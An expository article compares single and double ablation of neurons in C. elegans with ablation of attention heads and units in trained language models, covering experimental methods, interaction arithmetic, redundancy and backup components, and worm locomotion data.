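# Neuron ablation in C. elegans and in trained neural networks: does removing one or two units show which ones matter?

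## Ablation in the worm and in trained networks

Ablation is the removal or silencing of part of a system to see what changes. Neuroscientists do this in animals such as *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), a roundworm about a millimetre long with so few neurons that an experimenter can identify each one. Machine-learning researchers switch off a component of a trained neural network, run the network again on the same inputs and measure how much worse it does. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) discusses ablation among the methods the two fields share.

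Researchers often use such experiments to make an ablation ranking, which orders parts by how much performance changes when each is removed alone. Does such a ranking, or one made by removing two parts at a time, show which parts a behaviour depends on? It may not, because when several parts can do the same job, removing one may change nothing.

The answer matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers' evidence that certain components produce a behaviour is often that the behaviour weakened when they ablated those components. A developer who deletes the top-ranked components to remove an unwanted behaviour may find that it survives because other components take over. A developer who deletes low-ranked components to make a model cheaper to run may damage it, since components that look useless one at a time may be indispensable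 as a group.

The exhaustive single and double ablations of *C. elegans* are simulations on its wiring diagram. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, removed each type of neuron in turn from a mathematical model of the network, and *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) extended the approach to pairs and triplets of neurons. Ablations in living worms have been selective. Yan and colleagues followed their simulation by testing five neurons with laser ablation. Chew, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons*, published the videos from those tests and described ablating every single neuron as a long-term goal. No such survey seems to have been completed since. Work on pairs has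 also been selective. A conference talk, *Atlas of Neuron Perturbations Affecting Behavioral Timing in C. elegans*, covered silencing one or two neurons at a time among interneurons already known to matter for chemotaxis, the worm's movement along chemical gradients.

### The worm and its connectome

Most of this work uses hermaphrodites, the self-fertilising sex, which have 302 neurons as adults. The number does not vary between animals, and experimenters can identify each neuron by its position and by the sequence of cell divisions that produced it. A result about a named neuron in one worm therefore applies to the same neuron in other worms.

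The worm's connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which. Anatomists produced it by cutting worms into very thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each nerve fibre from one image to the next. It has two kinds of connection. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter that acts on another, so the connection has a direction. A gap junction is a channel that couples two neurons electrically, and modellers treat it as running both ways. The version Yan and colleagues used has 95 muscles and 279 neurons, with 2,194 synaptic connections and 1,028 gap junctions among the neurons. It leaves out the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three others that don't connect to the rest of the network.

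*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents a revised wiring diagram and describes three broad categories of neurons. Sensory neurons respond to conditions such as touch or a chemical. Motor neurons connect to muscles. Interneurons are all the rest, about half of all neuron types. The response to gentle touch involves all three. A touch near the head excites the sensory neurons ALM and AVM, which signal through interneurons to the motor neurons, and the worm backs away. A touch near the tail excites a different sensory neuron, PLM, and the worm moves forward.

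The connectome has gaps, which carry over to every simulation built on it. Varshney and colleagues described their diagram as near-complete, with some chemical synapses missing because parts of the body were sparsely sampled. Many gap junctions are probably missing too, because they are hard to see in the micrographs. The reconstruction combined partial images of three worms, one of them a male. The images also don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, so the connectome shows which neurons could influence which others but not what that influence is.

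Anatomists group the 302 neurons into classes by type. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (2021), a survey of gene activity across all the worm's neuron types, gives the number of anatomically distinct classes as 118, while Yan and colleagues sorted the neurons in their smaller network into 103. Most sensory neurons and interneurons come in left-right pairs, and their names reflect this. For example, the interneuron class AVA, which is involved in backward movement, consists of AVAL on the left and AVAR on the right. Motor neurons along the body form repeating series, such as the six members of the class DD. A few classes, such as PDB, have a single member.

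Most experiments on living worms have removed a whole class of neurons at once. Removing AVAL and AVAR together is a single ablation of the class AVA. It is better to reserve the term "double ablation" for removing two neurons from different classes, or two units in a network, because a left neuron and its right partner are the pair most likely to have the same function.

### Killing a neuron

The most common method is to destroy the cell's nucleus with a laser. Fang-Yen, Gabel and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure in *Laser Microsurgery in Caenorhabditis elegans*. The experimenter places young larvae on a pad of agar under a microscope, usually with sodium azide in the agar to stop them moving, then finds the target either from its position and the speckled look of neuronal nuclei or with a fluorescent protein that marks the cell. Killing the cell takes 20 to 200 laser pulses, and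 the damage is usually visible within a minute. The nucleus may disappear, for instance, or have a scar across it. A loss of fluorescence is not enough to show damage, because the laser may only have bleached the marker. The experimenter discards any animal with a punctured skin, returns the others to food, and checks at least an hour later that the cell is dead. Experimenters often wait until the worm is an adult to test its behaviour.

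The timing of an ablation affects what researchers can learn from it. A neuron can keep working without its nucleus, and worms that lost the nuclei of their touch cells in the third larval stage still had functioning touch cells as adults. When the laser is used in the first larval stage, the neurons' fibres stop working within 24 to 48 hours in the several neuron types that researchers have checked. But killing neurons early also gives the rest of the nervous system time to adjust. Fang-Yen and colleagues cite a study of male worms in which killing certain sensory neurons in adulthood weakened attraction to hermaphrodites, whereas killing the same neurons before sexual maturity did not. The remaining neurons probably changed to compensate for the loss, which preserved the behaviour. An experimenter who had tried only the early operation could have concluded that the killed neurons played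 no part in attraction.

Killing neurons genetically avoids the work at the microscope. The researcher joins a gene for a toxic product to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches genes on only in certain cells, and every worm of the resulting strain loses those cells. An overactive form of the gene *mec-4* kills the six touch neurons, and other genes used this way encode caspases, enzymes that carry out a cell's own death programme. Many neurons, however, have no promoter that is active in them alone. Chelur and Chalfie eased this problem in 2007 by splitting a caspase into two parts and putting each under a different promoter, so that only cells in which both promoters are active die. In *Photo-inducible cell ablation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, neurons carry a protein that produces a destructive form of oxygen under blue light, so the experimenter can choose when to kill them by turning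 on the light.

### Silencing a neuron during a test

A researcher can also quiet a neuron for the length of an experiment without killing it. Pokala, Liu and colleagues introduced a widely used way to do this in *Inducible and titratable silencing of Caenorhabditis elegans neurons in vivo*. They gave chosen neurons HisCl1, a fruit fly channel that opens in the presence of histamine. The open channel lets chloride ions into the cell, making it harder to excite. Worms have no histamine receptors of their own, and in *The RFamide receptor DMSR-1 regulates stress-induced sleep in C. elegans*, animals without the channel behaved much the same with or without histamine.

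For example, in *A versatile site-directed gene trap strategy to manipulate gene activity*, researchers put the channel into the neurons that use *aex-2*, a gene involved in defecation. These worms defecated normally without histamine but failed completely on 10 millimolar histamine. Worms that had the channel gene but nothing to switch it on in those neurons defecated normally even with histamine, so histamine alone did not cause the failure.

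Silencing a neuron leaves less time for compensation than killing it in the larva does, and the same strain can serve as its own control. However, silencing may be incomplete. It may also begin too early, because the channel sometimes leaks without histamine, as *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance* notes. The same experimenters also used tetanus toxin, which leaves a neuron alive but blocks the release of its transmitters.

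Neurons can also be silenced with light. *Compressed sensing-based approach identifies modular neural circuitry driven learned pathogen avoidance* describes 29 strains whose neurons carry a light-driven inhibitor, each strain with a different promoter. Together, the strains covered 87 neuron classes. Each strain silences several types at once, so the researchers had to infer which types mattered by comparing results across strains. They chose this design because testing each type separately across the whole nervous system takes so much labour.

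### Mock-ablated controls

A worm that has had a neuron ablated has also been anaesthetised and survived two transfers. Experimenters therefore compare it not with untouched worms but with mock-ablated ones, which go through every step except the laser. Chew and colleagues used mock-ablated worms of the same genotype, mounted them in azide in the same way, and recorded them on the same days as the ablated worms.

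Mock treatment matters because handling alone can alter behaviour. In nearly all the laser experiments in *lin-12 Notch functions in the adult nervous system of C. elegans*, mock-treated worms with altered activity of the gene *lin-12* reversed direction slightly less often than untreated worms of the same kind. Comparing ablated worms with untreated ones would have counted that difference as an effect of removing the neuron. Mock treatment cannot reveal stray damage from the laser, so Fang-Yen and colleagues recommend killing the cells around the target while sparing the target.

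This care limits how many ablations anyone can test. Chew and colleagues filmed at least 20 adults per treatment for 15 minutes each. At that rate, testing all 302 single ablations would take about 63 days of continuous video, not counting controls. Testing all 45,451 pairs would take more than 900,000 operated worms and about 26 years of video.

### The units of a trained network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A network contains many neurons in successive layers, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Here, "unit" means any part of a trained network that a researcher can ablate. It may be one neuron, a whole block of layers, an attention head, or a direction, the last two of which need more explanation.

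Attention heads are components of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. For each position, an attention head computes how relevant other positions are and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so researchers can easily disable one while the others keep running. BERT, an early transformer used in many ablation studies, has 144 heads, so testing each one alone takes 144 evaluations.

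Heads do not overwrite the vector at a position. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and so do the feed-forward blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention. For one position the final vector is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_i h_i + \sum_j m_j$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector of the token, the $h_i$ are the outputs of the heads and the $m_j$ those of the feed-forward blocks. It would be natural to expect that deleting a head merely subtracts its term from the sum. But later components take the residual stream as their input, so their own outputs can change after the deletion, and the total effect may be larger or smaller than the missing term.

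Researchers can also ablate a direction in a layer's activity. At any given moment, that activity is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A network may represent a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, along a direction in that space that involves many neurons at once. To ablate a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher replaces each vector $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$. This removes the component of $x$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

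Ablation at least tests whether an attention head causes a behaviour, while a pattern of attention can accompany a behaviour without causing it. For a time, many researchers looked only at what each head attends to. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount why confidence in that approach fell. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often made little difference, while removing tokens with little attention was sometimes catastrophic.

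### Replacing a unit's output and measuring the effect

Experimenters have far better access to a network than to a worm. They can record every unit, ablate any of them exactly, and restore the network to start again. The intact network, run on the same inputs, serves as the control in place of a mock-ablated worm. Experimenters still have to decide what to substitute for the ablated unit's output, and there are three common choices.

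Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average output over a dataset, so later layers are less likely to receive values that never occur in normal operation. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's output on another input, which the researcher may pick at random or choose to differ from the original in one respect.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which units appear to matter. If an attention head produces nearly the same output on every input, later layers may come to rely on that output as a constant. Zero ablation removes the constant and may do great damage, while mean ablation preserves it and does almost none. The network needs the head's output but doesn't use any information in it about the particular input. If a ranking doesn't state its ablation method, readers can't tell whether it measures the network's need for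 a head's output or its use of input-specific information in that output.

The last choice is how to measure the change. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit margin is the right answer's logit minus a rival's. After "The capital of France is", the margin might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the power of the margin, so a margin of 3 means that the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Rome". If an ablation cuts the margin to 1, the ratio falls to about 2.7. "Paris" still beats "Rome", so the number of right answers could stay the same even though the margin has fallen.

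## What removing one part or two can establish

As the "Paris" example shows, an ablation can seem harmless by one measure and damaging by another. So calling a part essential means only that removing it alone impairs a stated function, by a stated measure and under stated conditions.

For a language model, the conditions include the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can replace a unit's output on this prompt with its output on "The Louvre is in". If the model stops answering "Rome", the unit carries information about the landmark. Using the unit's output on an Italian version of the original prompt tests for information about the language instead. A unit may be essential in only one of these tests, and neither result extends to untested prompts.

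A part is sufficient if it can support the function when the alternatives to it are disabled. To test this in a neural network, researchers restore one unit's output instead of removing it. They run the model on a corrupted prompt that it answers incorrectly, and copy in the unit's output from a run that it answered correctly. If the model then gives the right answer, that output was sufficient to restore it.

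Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that breaking a component and restoring it can lead to different conclusions. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Breaking either component prevents the correct answer, so both are essential. On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back. Restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron responds only if "Peace" is also present. The neuron still does not produce the answer alone, since its restored output already reflects the head's contribution.

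### Two parts

Suppose an intact system scores 1 on some measure. Let $L_A$ be the loss from removing part A alone, $L_B$ the loss from removing B alone, and $L_{AB}$ the loss from removing both. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

$$I_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

Five simple cases give the following values.

| Relation between A and B | $L_A$ | $L_B$ | $L_{AB}$ | $I_{AB}$ |
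|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B is idle until A fails, then replaces 70% of its work | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |
| B does harm unless A holds it back | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When either part suffices, both rank at the bottom in an ablation ranking, although losing them together destroys the function. Both rank at the top when both are needed, and removing the second after the first has no further effect. The 70% in the fourth row is roughly the share that backup components recovered in one language-model study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. *Derivation of genetic interaction networks from quantitative phenotype data* calls the last pattern a suppressive interaction, in which removing A has an effect and removing B as well abolishes it. An interaction of −1 therefore doesn't establish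 that both parts are needed without also considering the losses from removing each part alone.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the first three relations as OR, ADDER and AND gates. It reports all three in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, while the ADDER gates spanned the longest distances.

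The interaction, like the single losses, depends on the measure. Suppose two heads each contribute 2 to a total logit margin of 3. Removing either leaves a margin of 1, and removing both leaves −1. Measured by the margin, removing either head loses 2 and removing both loses 4, so the interaction is zero and the heads are independent. But if the measure is whether the model gives the right answer, the loss is 0 for either head alone and 1 for both, so the interaction is +1 and the heads look like substitutes.

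Whether two removals count as interacting also depends on the rule for what unrelated removals should do together. Geneticists call this rule a neutrality function, and *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* stresses that the choice of rule decides which genes count as interacting. Suppose two mutations each halve a cell's growth rate, and a cell with both grows at a quarter of the normal rate. If the rule multiplies the remaining growth rates, a quarter is the expected result for unrelated mutations. If it adds the losses, the expected loss is 1 but the observed loss is only 0.75, which counts as an interaction of −0.25. Ablation studies of networks mostly add losses, which makes sense for logits because contributions to the residual stream add up. It makes less sense for accuracy, which can't fall below zero.

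### Synthetic lethality

The idea of looking for pairs that matter only together comes from genetics. *Synthetic lethal gene pairs* recounts that early fruit fly researchers saw flies survive a mutation in either of two genes, *Bar* and *glass*, but die early in development with mutations in both. Theodosius Dobzhansky coined the term "synthetic lethality" in 1946 after finding that two chromosomes, each compatible with life, could produce a lethal combination when they exchanged segments. Cancer researchers now look for such pairs because a tumour may already have lost one of the two genes. A drug that blocks the other should then kill the tumour's cells and spare healthy ones.

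*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* applied the idea to neurons, with loss of muscle control as the outcome instead of death. A synthetic essential pair is two neurons that are each dispensable alone but essential together. Here too, a pair is essential only for a particular function, and *Synthetic ablations* points out that a nervous system has many functions. The interneuron classes AVA and AVD are an example in living worms. Worms that have lost only one class can still move backwards, but worms that have lost both cannot.

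When a cell survives either of two mutations but not both, the two affected genes are not necessarily substitutes for each other. *Synthetic Genetic Targeting of Genome Instability in Cancer* lists three mechanisms that can produce this result, including the partial loss of two proteins in the same essential pathway. Suppose a cell needs a pathway to run at 40% of its normal rate, and two mutations in different steps each halve the rate. The cell survives either mutation alone, because the pathway still runs at 50%, but dies when both reduce it to 25%, even though neither step can replace the other. Completely removing either step would kill the cell, which would show that the steps are not substitutes. Neuroscientists face the same problem with silencing methods that leave a neuron partly active.

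The sign of an interaction also depends on what is measured. Geneticists usually score growth or survival instead of loss, so a double mutant that does worse than expected has a negative interaction. *Genetic interaction networks* describes synthetic lethality as the extreme case of a negative interaction, and *Synthetic ablations* uses the same sign convention for neurons. The formula above counts losses, so a pair with a negative interaction under that convention has a positive one here.

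### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Parts are redundant if any one of them suffices for the function. Removing them together then does more damage than the sum of the single losses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls OR-like paths redundant in this sense. Several other studies of networks use "redundant" when the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablated a group of attention heads and a group of neurons in AlphaMed-8B, both separately and together. The separate losses add up to 7.628, but the loss from ablating both groups together was 1.806 smaller. The study calls this difference redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model trained on gene activity in cells, also treats a joint effect smaller than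 the sum of the separate effects as redundancy.

A shortfall can arise because two parts carry overlapping information, because they form successive steps of one process, or because one suppresses the other. Sometimes the measured losses rule out substitution. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Ablating two of its heads together lowered the average logit difference by 0.732, while the losses from ablating each one alone add up to 2.244. At least one of the single losses was therefore 1.122 or more, so removing both heads did less harm than removing that one alone. If either head could do the job, both single losses would have been small. This looks more like the last row of the table, with one head harming performance once the other is gone.

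Part of the confusion may come from whether a researcher adds parts or removes them. If A and B can each do the job, adding either one to nothing gains 1, and adding both still gains only 1. The joint gain is 1 less than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction is −1. Removing the same parts gave an interaction of +1. For two parts, the sign always flips between adding and removing. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, write that interaction scores are usually read as synergy when positive and redundancy when negative. That reading suits gains from adding parts, but applied to losses from ablation, it mislabels substitutes as synergy.

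By the same arithmetic, the effect of a single ablation already includes interactions. When both parts are needed, A achieves nothing alone, yet removing it lowers performance by 1, entirely because A depends on B. If either part is enough, removing A changes nothing, even though A alone would give full performance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this for activation patching, which copies outputs between runs. The effect attributed to one component also includes its interactions with the states of the others. In the IOI circuit, this hid some components and made others look more important than they were.

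Two parts can also be redundant for one function and not for another. Jain, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo*, describe such a case in *C. elegans*. The genes *efn-4* and *sax-3* have redundant roles in shaping the embryo, where losing both can be lethal. They also help the neuron PQR reach its place in the tail. PQR was misplaced in 71% of *efn-4* mutants, 29% of worms with one *sax-3* mutation and 75% of worms with both. Adding the *sax-3* mutation to the *efn-4* mutation made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the genes probably act in a common pathway to position PQR.

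### Degeneracy

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that biologists should distinguish redundancy between identical parts from degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can perform the same function. The genetic code was already a familiar example of degeneracy, since different codons can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally found degeneracy at every level of biology, from genes to populations. *Networked buffering* emphasises that degenerate parts overlap only partially, and compares them to vehicles in a fleet, which are interchangeable for some tasks but not for others.

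Degeneracy limits what an ablation on a narrow task can establish. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, imagines two neurons that both help a model predict the names of countries, one by detecting geographical terms and the other by detecting political terms. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron may be enough, so removing one changes little. On a question about rivers, only the geographical neuron would help. A developer who tested only on the first set of questions could delete that neuron without learning that it helps with questions about rivers.

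### Contribution and compensation

A part contributes in the intact system if its activity helps produce the output, even if the function would survive without it. Mueller uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together and either would have been enough to break it, both rocks contributed and neither was essential. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, only hers breaks the bottle, and Billy's is a backup. This is called preemption, and Mueller counts the backup heads of language models as an example.

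Ablation can miss the cause that acted if a backup fully replaces it. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. If Billy's aim is sure, stopping Suzy's rock leaves the bottle just as broken. Mueller suggests that in such cases of preemption ablation would find the cause that acted and miss only the backup, but that is true only when the backup is imperfect. In language models, backups tend to recover only some of the loss, so ablation usually still reveals the part that normally acts. When removing a part causes no loss, however, the part may do nothing or may have a complete backup. To tell which, a researcher also has to examine the intact system, for example by measuring how far a head's output directly raises the logit of the right answer.

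Compensation is a change in the remaining parts, after a removal, that preserves the function. A function can also survive without compensation. Either of the two rocks would break the bottle alone, so the bottle still breaks when one is removed, without any change in the other. Showing compensation therefore requires measuring what the remaining parts do before and after the ablation.

In a worm, the remaining neurons may change physically over hours or days. In a trained network that nobody retrains, the weights stay the same, and later units respond differently only because their inputs have changed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is therefore misleading to picture a dormant part switching on. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important upstream signal, with $\lambda = 1$ in the intact model and $\lambda = 0$ when the signal is gone,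 and measured the contribution $E$ of units further on. For most units the result was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with an "own" value of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so it pushes against the right answer. After the signal is gone, it contributes +0.5. An experimenter who compared only those two states would think the unit had switched to a different rule to make up for the loss, although it followed the same rule throughout. This still counts as compensation in the sense used here, because the unit's contribution changes, but the term should not imply a mechanism that detects the damage. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 units they tested across four language models, and 52 of the slopes were negative.

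### Three parts and more

Removing parts in pairs can detect two parts that substitute for each other, but not three. If any one of A, B and C is enough for a function, each single ablation leaves two working parts and each double ablation leaves one, so all six experiments show no loss. Only removing all three shows that the function depends on them, because the function is then lost completely. In general, removing fewer than $n$ parts from a group of $n$ complete substitutes causes no loss.

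Möbius inversion, a standard result in combinatorics, extends the definition of an interaction to groups of any size. Let $L_M$ be the loss from removing a set of parts $M$, with a loss of zero when nothing is removed. The interaction of a group $T$ is

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, L_A$$

where $A$ runs over all subsets of $T$ and the bars denote the number of parts in a set. For one part this is just the single loss, and for two it is the formula given earlier. For three it is

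$$I_{ABC} = L_{ABC} - L_{AB} - L_{AC} - L_{BC} + L_A + L_B + L_C$$

Each interaction is what remains of a joint loss after subtracting everything that smaller groups account for. Adding them all back therefore recovers the joint loss exactly:

$$L_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T$$

For the three substitutes, every single-part term and pairwise interaction is 0, and $I_{ABC}$ is +1. If all three parts are needed instead, removing any one, two or all three gives a loss of 1. Each single-part term is then 1, each of the three pairwise interactions is −1, and $I_{ABC}$ is +1, which add up to the joint loss of 1. The three-way interaction is +1 in both cases, so it can't identify the arrangement by itself either.

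A full account of $n$ parts requires ablating every combination of them, which takes $2^n - 1$ ablations. Three parts require only seven, and *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* ran all seven for each of eight groups of features. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of BERT's 144 heads, but not all of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible combinations.

Restoring parts can take far fewer tests than removing them. If any one of three parts is enough, a researcher who starts from a corrupted run and restores each part alone will find all three in three tests. This method fails when all three are needed, because restoring only one doesn't help, but removing each part alone will find them. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions. Both kinds of single test can still miss parts in mixed arrangements, such as two alternative pathways that each need two parts.

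### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Gong and colleagues proved two propositions about this problem. One is that a dormant backup and a unit that does nothing can give identical results on three measurements made one unit at a time in the intact network. The measurements are the unit's activity, the effect of a tiny change in that activity on the output, and the loss from ablating the unit alone.

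Their proof is a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while a primary set of units is present and 0 after its removal. Let $b$ be a backup with activity $a_b$, and let $n$ be an irrelevant unit with activity $a_n$. Both activities are 1 until an ablation sets them to 0. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that the behaviour depends on and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. With the primary set present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and neither does nudging its activity. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula. Now remove the primary set, so that $q = 0$ and the bracket reduces to $a_b$. The backup supplies the whole of $w$, and ablating it eliminates $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. Any ranking built from those three measurements must give the two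 units the same score, even though one of them can sustain the behaviour.

The result shows only that such a case is possible, and real backups usually do something in the intact network. It also doesn't use information about connections. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict how strongly a unit would respond to the loss of an upstream signal by comparing the two units' weights. A wiring diagram may therefore help researchers decide where to look for a backup that measurements of single units miss.

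The other proposition concerns what happens to a unit's effect after others are gone. Remove a set $S$, then remove the unit $u$ as well. The additional loss is $L_{S \cup \{u\}} - L_S$. Subtracting the loss from removing $u$ in the intact network gives the growth in its effect, and this equals the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$:

$$\left(L_{S \cup \{u\}} - L_S\right) - L_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

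This is because each of the two joint losses can be written as a sum of interactions. Those that do not involve $u$ appear in both sums and cancel. This leaves $u$'s own single loss, which the last subtraction removes, and its interactions with every possible group from $S$. In the example of three substitutes, if $S$ contains A and B, removing C causes no loss in the intact system but a loss of 1 after A and B are gone, so the growth is 1. The interactions of C with A and with B are both zero, so all of the growth comes from the three-way interaction.

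A researcher can therefore find the total without measuring every combination. Checking all the candidates takes two ablation runs for each, plus one run of the intact network and one without $S$. Gong and colleagues applied the identity to the changes in all of a model's logits at once and ranked units by how much the size of their effect grew. They used this ranking to recover known backup heads in GPT-2 small.

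A growth of zero does not prove that a unit is unrelated to $S$, since positive and negative interactions can cancel. The researcher must also choose $S$ before using the method. This is easy when some units have a clear effect when removed alone and others may be backing them up. But when several units each do the same job at full strength, none stands out in an ablation ranking, so the researcher has no obvious set to remove first.

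## Removing neurons from living worms

Researchers who remove several kinds of neuron from a worm at once usually choose the combination using the wiring diagram or what they already know about the behaviour. The best-known combination is AVA and AVD, which Martin Chalfie and colleagues reported in 1985 as a synthetic essential pair for backward movement, after laser experiments on the touch circuit. Later experiments have complicated this result, partly because researchers measure backward movement in different ways.

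### Backward movement

In *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion*, Rakowski, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) killed AVA in young larvae and later filmed the worms crawling on a plate without food. Mock-ablated worms reversed 5.3 times a minute and moved backwards for an average of 2.8 seconds at a time. Worms without AVA reversed 10.3 times a minute, but for only about half a second. Removing AVA would therefore seem to make worms back up more if an experimenter counted reversals, but to severely impair backward movement if the experimenter timed them.

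Rakowski and colleagues also cite an experiment on worms that had lost AVA, AVD and a third class associated with backward movement, AVE. These worms reversed about as often as intact ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 1985 result. The two experiments may have measured different abilities, since a worm that can't back away from a touch might still make brief reversals as it crawls.

AVA alone is close to essential for some kinds of reversal. *The C. elegans Male Exercises Directional Control during Mating* describes males that back up when blue light activates PVY and PVX, two neurons they use when searching for a mate's vulva. Of the males without AVA, 25% paused and failed to reverse, and another 56% moved back by a median of one micrometre, about a thousandth of a worm's length.

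How redundant the gentle-touch reflex looks also depends on the measure. In *Synaptic and neural pathway redundancy enables the robustness of a sensory-motor reflex*, He, Fong and colleagues (2026) mapped the molecules that connect the touch neurons to the interneurons. They found redundancy between whole pathways, synapses and molecules. Some synapses seemed redundant in a simple touch test, but their contributions added up when the researchers measured the extent of the worm's reversal. He and colleagues suggest that a longer reversal may help a worm escape predators, so a connection that seems unnecessary on an agar plate could matter in the wild.

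They also found that the circuit changes as the worm grows. Some larval synapses disappear, and a second pathway forms that activates additional interneurons. Removing the same connection could therefore have different effects in a larva and an adult.

### Combined removals in the locomotion circuit

AVA was one of seven neuron classes that Rakowski and colleagues studied. Five of them are command interneurons, which connect directly to the motor neurons that drive crawling. In the conventional account, AVB and PVC control forward movement, and AVA, AVD and AVE control backward movement. The other two are ASH, a sensory neuron, and DVA, which also connects to motor neurons.

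The researchers performed 17 different operations on first-stage larvae: six single ablations, six double, four triple and one quadruple. They tested 4 to 22 worms per operation, along with 43 mock-ablated controls. They let each worm settle on the test plate for five minutes, filmed it for another five, and analysed the middle four minutes of the recording.

The controls moved forward for an average of 8.98 seconds at a time. The table gives the corresponding average for each double ablation and its two single ablations. The last column gives the result of applying the interaction formula to these averages, with the loss measured in seconds of forward movement.

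| Classes removed | First alone (s) | Second alone (s) | Both (s) | Interaction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, AVB | 0.71 | 2.26 | 0.56 | −6.6 |
| AVA, PVC | 0.71 | 12.0 | 4.09 | −0.4 |
| AVB, PVC | 2.26 | 12.0 | 0.91 | +4.4 |
| DVA, PVC | 1.51 | 12.0 | 2.18 | +2.4 |
| ASH, AVA | 12.6 | 0.71 | 1.91 | +2.4 |
| ASH, AVB | 12.6 | 2.26 | 2.05 | +3.8 |

Of the six neuron classes that the researchers removed individually, AVA had the largest effect on the average forward run, followed by DVA and AVB. Removing AVA cut the average run by more than 90%, although the conventional account assigns it to backward movement.

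The large negative interaction between AVA and AVB is weak evidence about how the two neurons work together. The losses from removing each one alone add up to 15 seconds, but an intact worm can lose only about 9 seconds, so the loss from removing both had to be smaller than the sum.

Whether AVA and PVC appear to interact depends on how we assume the effects of unrelated removals combine. If the effects add, worms without both should move forward for 3.7 seconds at a time, close to the 4.1 seconds observed, which suggests no interaction. If each removal multiplies the duration by a constant factor, the prediction is only 0.95 seconds, far below the observed duration, which suggests a strong interaction.

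AVB and PVC interact whether their effects are added or multiplied. For worms without either neuron, adding the effects predicts forward runs of 5.3 seconds and multiplying them predicts 3.0, but the actual runs lasted 0.9. Removing PVC alone seemed to lengthen forward runs, although the increase of 3 seconds was only about one and a half times its standard error. In worms without AVB, removing PVC as well shortened the runs from 2.3 seconds to 0.9, a more reliable difference even though only five worms had both neurons removed. Ranking neurons by single ablations would suggest that PVC hinders forward movement or does little for it, but worms without AVB seem to depend on PVC to move forward.

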